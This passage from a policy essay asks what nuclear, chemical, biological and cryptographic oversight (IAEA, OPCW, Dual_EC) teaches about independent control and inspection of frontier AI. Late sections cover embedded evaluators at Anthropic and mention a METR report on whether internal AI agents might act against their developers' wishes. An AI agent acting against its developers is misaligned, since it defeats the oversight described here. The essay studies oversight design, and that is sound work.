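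The agency also changed its methods. In May 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement under which countries report more of their activities. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice and take environmental samples, such as dust that may hold traces of uranium. These powers directly address what went wrong at Tuwaitha. But the protocol is voluntary, as the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung notes, and a country planning to cheat has a reason not to sign.

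### North Korea

North Korea declared its nuclear material in May 1992, and inspectors soon found that its plutonium did not match its nuclear waste, which suggested that it had made more plutonium than it admitted. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), the agency then asked to see two sites that seemed to hold waste, and North Korea refused. In February 1993 the director general demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused again and announced that it would leave the NPT.

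On 1 April the Board reported North Korea to the Security Council. According to the United Nations, the Council "invited" North Korea to meet its obligations, and China and Pakistan abstained even on that. In 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor so hastily that inspectors could no longer work out the reactor's history. The Board suspended all technical help except medical help, and three days later North Korea left the agency.

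A deal with the United States that October achieved more than the Board's penalty. North Korea froze its reactor and related plants in return for fuel oil and the promise of two new reactors, and inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze. When the deal collapsed in December 2002, North Korea cut the agency's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled the inspectors. It declared on 10 January 2003 that the NPT no longer bound it, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

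By then governments had had 13 years' warning. More intrusive inspections might have revealed how much plutonium North Korea was hiding, but governments already knew it was hiding some and could not agree on how to respond.

### Iran

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in (Reuters, *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since.

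The agency therefore cannot say what has happened to 440.9 kg of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons. It treats 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need, as roughly enough for one weapon when the uranium is highly enriched. The missing stockpile could therefore supply about:

440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 = 10.6 weapons

Rafael Grossi, the head of the UN nuclear agency, has warned that Iran could build as many as ten nuclear bombs. Inspectors should normally check highly enriched uranium every month, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). By November 2026 they had not seen Iran's for 17 months. They also did not know the exact location of a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which they had been due to visit on the day the bombing began.

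Iran has allowed the agency some access. It agreed in September 2025 on a way to restore inspections, but suspended the agreement when UN sanctions returned. Inspectors did get back into many undamaged sites that autumn. Davenport (2025) reports in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that the Board then passed another critical resolution and Iran cancelled the agreement. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the agency inspected only the Bushehr power plant in the quarter before the Board's November meeting.

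The Board was slow as well. Under the Statute, the Board "shall report" non-compliance to the Security Council, but it waited 15 months before doing so on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. The United States, Britain, France and Germany, which sponsored the resolution, called the report a "mandatory action" in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) and said the Board had postponed it to give Iran more time. Pausing for diplomacy may have been wise, but it shows that governments can treat a compulsory step as optional.

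Eight days later, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to keep a panel of experts monitoring sanctions on Iran, although 11 of the Council's 15 members voted for it. China blamed the United States for abandoning the 2015 nuclear deal and attacking Iran during negotiations, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), argued that no country can open sites that are under attack, and that the agency itself had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety. The agency answers that it could return at short notice and that no technical reason prevents it. Iran's argument also does not explain why Iran has not at least reported where the uranium is, which it could do without taking anyone near a bombed building.

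Iran may fear that such a report would become a list of targets. The United States sits on the Board, has bombed sites that the agency used to inspect, and has offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's programme. Even an honest inspectorate can lose access if the inspected country expects other members to use the findings in a war. A country asked to reveal where its largest AI data centres are would have the same worry.

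### Regulators in the wrong ministry

National nuclear regulators provide evidence about a different problem, which arises when the same body polices and promotes a technology. From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission both encouraged civilian nuclear power and licensed the reactors. Critics thought that it neglected safety for the industry's sake, and in 1974 Congress split it. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, and another agency took over research and development. Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, requires countries to ensure "effective separation" between a regulator and any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The convention has no penalties and relies on meetings at which countries review one another's reports.

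Japan had joined the convention, but its regulator still belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 a tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. A parliamentary inquiry under Kiyoshi Kurokawa concluded in 2012 that the disaster was "profoundly manmade". The regulator and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total blackout. The regulator knew that TEPCO had not prepared for one, but did not specifically instruct it to. In the 1990s, regulators had asked the power companies to write the explanation of why they did not need to plan for a long blackout.

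The inquiry blamed the companies' greater expertise as well as the regulator's place in government. Moving an overseer to another ministry does not close the gap in expertise, and an AI overseer that relies on companies to explain their own models would have the same weakness. Still, Japan's replacement regulator has done better. Japan gave it five commissioners with fixed terms and restricted its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power, so staff have less reason to please a future employer. In 2024 the regulator formally refused a reactor restart for the first time, because there might be an active fault under the reactor at Tsuruga.

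The United States, by contrast, has been reducing the independence of its regulators. In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their major rules to the White House for review. In May he ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its radiation standards. On 13 June he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a reason, although the law required one. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, such a requirement would probably not protect a commissioner.

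Trump made a serious complaint in his May order. He noted that only two of the reactors the commission had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. A safety regulator with no responsibility for energy supply may be too cautious, because the public notices accidents but not the clean power stations that were never built. But high construction costs and weak demand also stopped many projects, and giving the commission deadlines addresses delay more directly than dismissing a commissioner does. After Hanson's dismissal, the remaining commissioners had reason to wonder whether they would lose their jobs for refusing a licence.

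CAISSI is in much the same position as Japan's old regulator, because the Commerce Department exists to promote American business.

### The plan to own the dangerous parts

In 1946, long before Iraq hid its nuclear work next door to the inspectors, a committee of American officials concluded that inspection alone would fail. Dean Acheson of the State Department led the committee, and David Lilienthal led its technical advisers, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They argued in their report that if countries owned enrichment plants, inspectors would have to guess what each country meant to do with the uranium. They also doubted that good scientists would want to spend their careers policing nuclear work.

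The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed that an international authority own the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, including uranium mines and enrichment plants. Countries could run safer facilities, such as research reactors. Any enrichment plant outside the authority would be illegal, whatever its owner said it was for. The authority's scientists would know the technology well enough to recognise cheating, because they would be running it.

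Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the UN that June. He added a rule that no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and said that the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open its mines and factories while only the United States had the bomb. It wanted to keep its veto and to ban and destroy the bombs first, which would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check that other countries were not building bombs. In December a UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949. Soviet scientists were already working on that bomb in 1946, so a more tactful proposal might have failed too.

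AI would probably cause a similar dispute over timing, because the leading country would want to keep its lead until the controls worked. International ownership would also be riskier for AI than for nuclear material. An authority that owned the world's enriched uranium would still have had to build a bomb, whereas one that owned all frontier AI could use it immediately. Whoever took control of the authority would have the exclusive access that Forethought warns about.

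### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, including Sam Altman, wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. This agency would inspect and test any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could restrict the project's use. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea the next month but said only member states could create such an agency.

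States have not created an international agency to oversee AI. In 2024 a UN advisory body decided not to recommend one yet, though it said that an agency with powers of verification and enforcement might become necessary if the risks grew. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a regular meeting on AI governance. Neither has the power to carry out inspections.

Some researchers have proposed stronger arrangements. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues suggested that an international body certify countries' regulation of AI instead of inspecting companies. Countries could refuse to trade in AI products with any country that lacked a certificate, so the penalty would not depend on the Security Council. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, drafted a treaty that would cap the size of training runs.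 The treaty would also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s.

The newest proposal is much looser. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

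- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

The announcement does not propose an inspectorate or penalties, or say who would choose the independent experts. Britain is offering to have its AI Security Institute test companies' models, but the institute is part of a ministry, so other governments may not regard it as independent.

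The core principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". This addresses the danger of AI escaping human control, but not the danger of a few people holding that control, since a dictator with an obedient army of drones would satisfy the principle.

### What an inspector could count

If someone steals 25 kg of uranium, nuclear inspectors can find that the accounts are 25 kg short, but an inventory would not reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, because the original stays in place. Even a model as large as Kimi K3 would fit on a portable drive. An international agency could therefore do little about a model that had already leaked, and would have to concentrate on the training of new ones.

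Training a frontier model takes many chips, which use a lot of electricity. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, a cluster of 100,000 would draw 140 megawatts, about as much as 115,000 American homes. Satellite images can show the buildings, substations and cooling equipment that such a cluster requires. Electricity also helped inspectors in Iraq, who noticed that a site called Tarmiya had far too large a supply for the transformer factory Iraq said it was.

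Large training sites are also fewer than nuclear facilities, of which the IAEA covers more than a thousand. But finding a data centre does not show what it is used for, since the same chips can train a dangerous model or recommend videos. Small clusters are also hard to find. The 16 chips in the proposed treaty would use about as much power as 20 homes, so an agency would have to track chips from the factory instead of looking for buildings.

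If it had a complete list of chips, it would not need to inspect them all. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips keep occasional records of what they are computing, which inspectors could compare with a developer's account of its training. Suppose a country has a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1%, for a forbidden run. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, the chance that they miss the run is:

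0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

The calculation assumes that nobody has tampered with the records and that the list includes every chip. The second kind of assumption failed in Iraq, where inspectors carefully checked what the government had declared while the bomb programme went on in other buildings.

Limits on computing power would also go out of date. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall much from year to year, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the requirement fell by two-thirds every year, a model that needed 100,000 chips today would need only about 1,200 in four years. The agency would have to keep lowering its threshold, and so inspect more and more sites that had nothing to do with frontier AI.

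The politics would also be harder. The IAEA does most of its safeguards work in countries that have promised not to have nuclear weapons, while the strongest military powers largely exempt themselves. An AI agency would have to begin with the United States and China, which have the best models and could each veto any penalty in the Security Council. The 1987 INF Treaty may be a better precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites and either could respond to a violation by leaving the treaty.

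### Inspecting for other governments

The IAEA checks states on behalf of other states. Inspectors at Bushehr check whether Iran has diverted uranium to a bomb that it could use against another country. If Iran used the plant's electricity to run a system for tracking dissidents, that would not break its safeguards agreement, and the inspectors would have no reason to report it.

An AI agency modeled on nuclear oversight could verify that no government was training a forbidden AI system, even as those governments used permitted systems against their own citizens. It might even make such abuse easier. A treaty that moved all large clusters into sites that governments approved and monitored would give officials more control over who could use frontier AI. Governments would also write the treaty, and they have much more interest in restraining their rivals than themselves.

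International inspection can protect citizens if governments agree to it. Under a 2002 addition to the UN Convention against Torture, a committee of independent experts can visit prisons and police cells in member countries and interview detainees in private. Each member country must also have its own independent inspectors. A similar treaty could let inspectors examine the AI systems that police and intelligence agencies use. But the United States, China and Russia have not joined the torture agreement. In Australia, which had joined, the committee ended a visit after two state governments kept it out of some of their facilities.

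## What chemical, biological and cryptographic oversight shows

In 2002 the United States was able to get the head of the chemical weapons inspectorate dismissed, partly because it paid so much of the inspectorate's budget. Biological weapons have no inspectorate, mainly because a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. In cryptography, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which now houses CAISI, trusted the NSA and approved a tool that the NSA could probably break.

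### Inspecting chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997, and nearly every country belongs to it. Members declare what they do with certain chemicals that could become weapons, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit the plants to check the declarations. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* describes these routine inspections as "cooperative events". A country with a secret weapons plant would leave it undeclared, as Iraq did with its nuclear programme.

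Challenge inspections are meant to catch undeclared plants. Any member can ask the OPCW's director-general to launch one in another member country, a right that the Center for Nonproliferation Studies calls a key element of the convention's verification system. The accused country cannot refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or 31 governments, vote against it within 12 hours. The accused country may cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons, and it can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site.

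No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have requested a challenge inspection. The likely reasons are political. A request might reveal how the accuser's spies got their information, and the accuser would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing. The accused country could also respond by demanding an inspection of one of the accuser's military bases. The first request will also seem more hostile the longer members go without making one.

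Syria looked like an obvious place for a first challenge inspection. In April 2018 a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma, killing about 43 people. Greengarden (2020) argued for one in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, and the Arms Control Association (2021) also urged members to set a precedent.

In June 2018, OPCW members voted to let the organisation identify who had used chemical weapons, after Russia had vetoed the renewal of a UN investigation that had been doing so. Russia voted against the new power too, but it has no veto in the OPCW. *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* recounts the first result, in 2020, when investigators found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces had carried out several attacks in March 2017.

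An AI inspectorate could usefully copy the rule that only a large majority can stop an inspection. But a 108-hour wait would be too long, because a company or ministry could delete a model and its records in minutes, while chemical weapons leave traces in soil and equipment that can last for weeks or longer. AI inspectors would need records that someone outside the company or ministry had been storing since before anyone was suspicious.

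### How the OPCW lost its director-general

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the OPCW's first director-general. In 2000 its members unanimously gave him a second term, due to end in May 2005. By early 2002 the United States wanted him removed, accusing him of mismanaging the organisation and acting without consulting its members. Bustani thought the real reason was that he was trying to persuade Iraq to join the convention, which would have brought inspectors into the country just as the American government was building its case for war.

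The United States paid about 22% of the OPCW's budget, and the organisation had already been cutting inspections because it was short of money. The Executive Council rejected an American no-confidence motion in March. The United States then obtained a special meeting of all members, which dismissed Bustani on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

The dismissal needed two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. It passed although fewer than half of the 98 governments that took part voted for it, and it would have failed if 18 of those that abstained had voted no. Abstaining was an easy choice for a government that disliked the dismissal but did not want to offend the United States.

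Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. According to Migalhas, a Brazilian legal news site, he argued that "lack of confidence" was too vague a reason and that the members had given in to political pressure. In *Judgment No. 2232*, issued in July 2003, the tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful because international officials cannot be independent if governments can dismiss them for such a vague reason. It awarded him his lost pay and €50,000 in damages. But he had not asked for his job back, and his successor had already been in office for a year. Like Hungary's data protection commissioner, he won in court after a government had succeeded in having him removed.

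There is a reasonable case for letting governments dismiss someone like Bustani. *Casenote*, a legal commentary on the judgment, points out that the head of an international organisation is not just an employee. The members are the closest thing the OPCW has to voters, and if they could never dismiss its head, an incompetent one could do harm for years. A better rule would keep the head in office until judges had approved the dismissal, as with a national overseer. It could also require the votes of two-thirds of all members, so that an abstention would count against dismissal.

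It is hard to tell how much the dismissal affected the OPCW's later conduct. The OPCW defied Russia by accusing Syria, but the United States welcomed the accusation, so this case does not show whether the OPCW would contradict the United States. The dismissal also made Bustani a useful witness for the OPCW's critics. In October 2020 Russia invited him to speak to the Security Council, where he would have criticised the OPCW's report on Douma, but other members blocked him.

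The lesson about money and removal applies to AI almost unchanged, because it has little to do with chemistry. Suppose an international AI inspectorate cost $100 million a year and one country paid 22% of that. A reserve of one year's budget could replace that country's money for about four and a half years, longer than a typical director's term. But a reserve could not replace access to models, and most leading AI companies are American. The United States could therefore threaten to keep inspectors away from those companies' models as well as withhold its money.

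### Why nobody inspects for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, but it has no inspectors, only a support office with about four staff. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council. Russia did this in 2022, claiming that the United States was supporting weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories, which both countries denied. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, and no neutral inspectorate existed that could have examined the laboratories and settled the matter.

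Such inspections are difficult because the convention bans biological work according to its purpose. Members may keep dangerous germs unless the types or quantities have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory needs anthrax to test an anthrax vaccine, and the same tanks can grow bacteria for vaccines or for bombs. Inspectors also cannot account for germs as they do for uranium, because someone who steals a few drops of a culture can grow more.

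The Soviet Union took advantage of this. After joining the convention, it hid a huge weapons programme inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. British and American experts toured some of its sites in January 1991 and saw much that looked suspicious, but their hosts told them the work was defensive. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme the next year.

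Iraq told UN inspectors that its Al Hakam plant made animal feed, but its purchases showed otherwise. In the late 1980s, it had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria. Its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so the imports would have supplied them for nearly two centuries. In July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons agents. It took the inspectors four years to get this admission, even though they had the Security Council's authority and suppliers' records.

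From 1995 to 2001 members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have created an inspectorate. Countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories and accepted some random visits, and inspectors could have investigated suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the nearly finished text, arguing that inspections would expose the secrets of American drug companies and biodefence laboratories without catching cheats. In December it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. The members suspended their conference for a year, and the negotiations never resumed.

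The American objection was partly right, since the visits to Biopreparat had shown how little a tour can prove. But the United States also had something to hide. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built and tested a model of a germ bomb and were planning to make a more dangerous strain of anthrax. The government said the work was defensive and therefore legal, which may well have been true, but other countries had no way to check.

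The present talks have modest aims. In December 2022 members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, including through verification, and hoped it would finish by the end of 2025. In December 2024 the group failed to agree even on two smaller steps, a body to review new science and a scheme to help members with biotechnology. It works by consensus, so any one government can block an agreement. The next review conference is due by 2027. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. AI could probably find suspicious patterns in trade records, such as Iraq's purchases, much faster than people. But other governments would want to know who had trained it, and its conclusions about the purpose of a laboratory's work would still be guesses.

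The purpose of an AI system is similarly hard to verify. A ministry can describe a system for tracking protesters as traffic management, and an inspector cannot determine its real purpose by measuring what it can do.

However, AI inspectors would have one big advantage over laboratory inspectors, because an AI system can log every request and so provide a record of use that a laboratory tank lacks. If a ministry asked a model to list everyone who had attended two protests, the log would make the purpose fairly clear. But these logs would also contain a government's most sensitive secrets, so it would probably object to the inspections much as the United States did in 2001.

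### A random number generator with a hidden key

Computers protect messages with secret keys, which they make from random numbers. True randomness is slow to collect, so software stretches a small amount of it into a long stream of numbers. Anyone who can predict the stream can work out the keys, however good the encryption is.

Dual_EC is a method of producing such a stream. It uses two published constants, called P and Q. They are points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure on which it is easy to multiply but practically impossible to divide. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, explain how the designer could keep a hidden key to it. The trick is easier to follow with small whole numbers:

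1. The designer chooses Q = 5 and a hidden key of 3, then publishes Q and P = 3 × 5 = 15.
2. A user's computer starts with a secret number, 7. It produces 7 × Q = 35 as its output, and part of the internet may see this.
3. The computer also calculates its next secret number, 7 × P = 105.
4. The designer sees the 35 and multiplies it by the hidden key: 35 × 3 = 105. The designer now has the computer's secret number.
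5. From then on, the designer can calculate everything the generator will produce, including encryption keys.

With ordinary numbers, anyone could find the hidden key by dividing 15 by 5. On an elliptic curve, nobody knows a practical way to do this, so the public cannot find the key or tell whether the designer kept it. The real generator also drops 16 bits of each output, but the designer only has to try up to 65,536 possibilities to recover them.

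The three cryptographers and several colleagues tested the attack on real software, after replacing the constants with their own so they would know the key. On a small computing cluster, they needed at most a few seconds to break a connection that used one version of RSA Security's BSAFE software library, and up to about three hours to break one that used Microsoft's software.

### How it became a standard

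The NSA supplied Dual_EC, and NIST was one of the bodies that made it a standard. In October 2004 NIST's John Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented the method at a workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for a random private key. The attack requires this private key. He added that the NSA had rejected a safer way of choosing Q, which he was not allowed to discuss publicly.

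NIST could have generated a new Q itself. Instead, it told users how to make their own constants but advised them not to, and it certified only products that used the NSA's. It also published the standard in June 2006, after researchers had shown earlier that year that the generator's output was not properly random.

In August 2007 the Microsoft researchers Shumow and Ferguson showed in a short conference talk, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, that someone could hold a key to the generator. They did not accuse anyone of planting a back door. In reply to a critical article by Bruce Schneier, NIST said it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and it kept the standard.

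In September 2013, newspapers used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to report that the NSA had a programme to weaken commercial encryption. The *New York Times* linked the programme to the NIST standard that included the Dual_EC random number generator. Reuters reported that December that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual_EC the preferred generator in its BSAFE software. NIST withdrew its support for the generator in April 2014. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) noted that the affair had cast doubt on NIST's reputation as an independent scientific agency, although suspicion among experts had kept the generator from wide use.

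Nobody has published the hidden key, so there is no direct proof that the NSA kept it. Richard George, a former technical director at the agency, said in 2014 that it had wanted Dual_EC in the standard for its own use and had expected nobody else to choose it because it was so slow. His account is hard to reconcile with the agency paying a company to make Dual_EC the default.

### What NIST got wrong

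NIST asked seven outside experts to examine what had happened, and its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology published their reports in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). One of them was the computer scientist Edward Felten, whom Trump later dismissed from the privacy board. Felten thought it highly likely that the NSA had a hidden key, but found that NIST had acted in good faith. NIST's staff should have asked whether to approve a method that could have a secret way in, rather than whether they thought it had one.

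NIST had no elliptic-curve specialist on its staff at the time. In one internal draft, Kelsey wrote "here's the limit of my competence" and asked for someone else, perhaps from the NSA, to check the passage. A 1989 agreement also let either NIST or the NSA refer a disputed standard to cabinet secretaries, and NIST could not proceed until the secretaries had settled the dispute. Felten thought this might have amounted to an NSA veto. The agencies dropped the provision in 2010, four years after NIST approved Dual_EC.

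Keeping the NSA away would have had drawbacks. When NIST's predecessor developed an encryption standard in the 1970s, the NSA changed part of the design without explanation. Outsiders suspected sabotage, but years later they discovered that the changes protected the standard against an attack they hadn't known about. The NSA also weakened the standard by pushing for a 56-bit key instead of a 64-bit one, which cut the number of possible keys by a factor of 256. NIST needed enough expertise of its own to tell which of the NSA's changes strengthened the standard and which weakened it.

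The committee therefore recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and be ready to reject the NSA's advice. It also suggested reviewing the requirement to consult the NSA, which is partly set by law. NIST says the law is meant to promote coordination and prevent agencies from issuing conflicting standards.

NIST is in a similar position with AI, since the NSA both chooses the models for the government's voluntary testing and uses such models itself. In August 2026, one of the NSA's top officials said it wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). CAISSI also draws on expertise from industry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes Scale's new test of the risks that AI models pose in chemistry. Scale is not obviously neutral, because Meta, which builds frontier models,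 bought 49% of it in 2025. There is no sign that either the NSA or Meta has distorted a test, but NIST's mistake over Dual_EC was to look for evidence of interference when it should have removed the opportunity for it.

Outsiders would also find it harder to catch a flawed AI test than a flawed cryptographic standard. NIST published Dual_EC in full, so Shumow and Ferguson, two researchers at Microsoft, could find the flaw without anyone's permission. Many tests of frontier models use secret questions on models that outsiders cannot inspect, so anything CAISI's staff missed might go unnoticed.

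### The suspicious numbers that turned out to be ordinary

The NSA also supplied the starting numbers, or seeds, for a set of elliptic curves that NIST adopted in 2000. These curves became some of the most widely used in the world. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the NSA did not explain where the seeds came from. A standard procedure scrambled each seed to produce a curve, so the NSA could not choose a curve directly. But it could have tried seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only the NSA knew about. Felten wrote in 2014 that there was no evidence of this, but nobody could rule it out.

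According to rumour, Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had made the seeds from a joke about giving himself and a colleague a pay rise. He died in 2023, unable to reconstruct the phrase. That year Valsorda, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, offered $12,288 for finding it, tripled if the winner gave the money to charity.

In October 2026 a team at Anthropic used the company's model Claude to find where the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from. They came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started with the time on a computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. Valsorda (2026) reproduced the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. The seed for the most widely used curve, for example, was generated from the clock time 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

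This leaves much less room for cheating. There are about 63 million seconds in two years. Valsorda generously assumes that the NSA could have picked any of them, and any of the first 16 suitable curves that each produced:

63 million × 16 ≈ 1 billion choices

The best-known theory of how the NSA might have rigged the curves needed about 2⁷⁰ choices, which is roughly a trillion times a billion. A billion choices would have been plenty if one curve in a million had a secret weakness, but mathematicians outside the NSA have studied these curves for more than 25 years and would probably have found a weakness that common.

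The NSA appears to have been innocent in this case, but people suspected it for decades because it had not explained a simple procedure. Valsorda thinks the speculation harmed confidence in sound encryption. He now recommends these curves over their main rival, though new standards designed to resist quantum computers are about to replace them.

AI testers could avoid some of this suspicion even when they have to keep their questions secret. Before testing a model, they could publish a hash, a short code computed from the questions and scoring rules that would change if anyone altered a word. A court or another evaluator with permission to see the test could later check that it matched the code. This would prove that nobody had changed the test after seeing the results, but someone independent would still need to read the questions to judge whether the test was any good.

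## Can private evaluators be independent of both companies and the state?

A private evaluator doesn't work for a minister, so nobody in government can simply dismiss its head. But it usually needs a company's permission to see anything, and governments have other ways to put pressure on it. An experiment with pollution auditors in India shows that changing who chooses and pays private inspectors can make them much more honest about the companies they inspect. That experiment relied on a regulator that could close factories, and private AI evaluators have no such regulator behind them.

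### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that they would see what Anthropic's own risk teams see and could publish without the company's editorial control.

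Anthropic has put much of this into practice. On 15 October, it announced that a team from METR had begun work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic supplies the six-person team with desks and equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also using SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

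Anthropic chose all three evaluators itself. It says that an evaluator should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR comes fairly close to this standard. It is funded by donations and refuses money from employees of frontier AI companies, though AI companies give it access to models and tokens to run them. Accenture is harder to reconcile with the standard because it set up a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to sell services built on Claude, which gives it a commercial interest in Claude's reputation.

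Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks rules like those for accountants would probably force METR to step aside.

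The company's power to withdraw access is the most serious of these problems. Anthropic would get bad publicity if it ended METR's access after promising it would be permanent, but it could also let the arrangement weaken slowly by answering questions late or leaving evaluators out of meetings. The social ties are harder to judge, because almost everyone who understands frontier models has worked with people who build them.

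Legal authority does not solve this problem either. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators. One of them, Carmen Segarra, examined Goldman Sachs from inside for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which dismissed her in 2012. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about Goldman's handling of conflicts of interest. The New York Fed said it had dismissed her for poor performance, and a court threw out her lawsuit without deciding who was right about the finding.

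### What METR may publish

Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but may redact any non-public information from its reports, including evidence for those conclusions. METR may disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended heavily on the missing information.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR freely shared its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR said much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points where another expert might have disagreed.

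Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other AI developers. This is sensible, since a detailed public account of how to accelerate AI research could make the race more dangerous. But a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same reason, and outsiders could not tell whether it was the real one. To address this problem, the Institute for Security and Technology suggests, in its comments on the transparency reports that OpenAI proposed, that companies file an unredacted version with a regulator and that someone other than the company settle disputes over redactions.

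Companies have sometimes redacted less. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR said they had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted this. Research speed is probably a more valuable commercial secret than an agent's misbehaviour.

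METR also has a good way of exposing a company's influence on its judgement. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an Anthropic risk report, one of the original text and one that took account of planned changes, and explained how they differed. By comparing such versions, readers could see if a company had persuaded an evaluator to soften a criticism.

### The White House Accord

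The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September would extend outside checks to the rest of the industry. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
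3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

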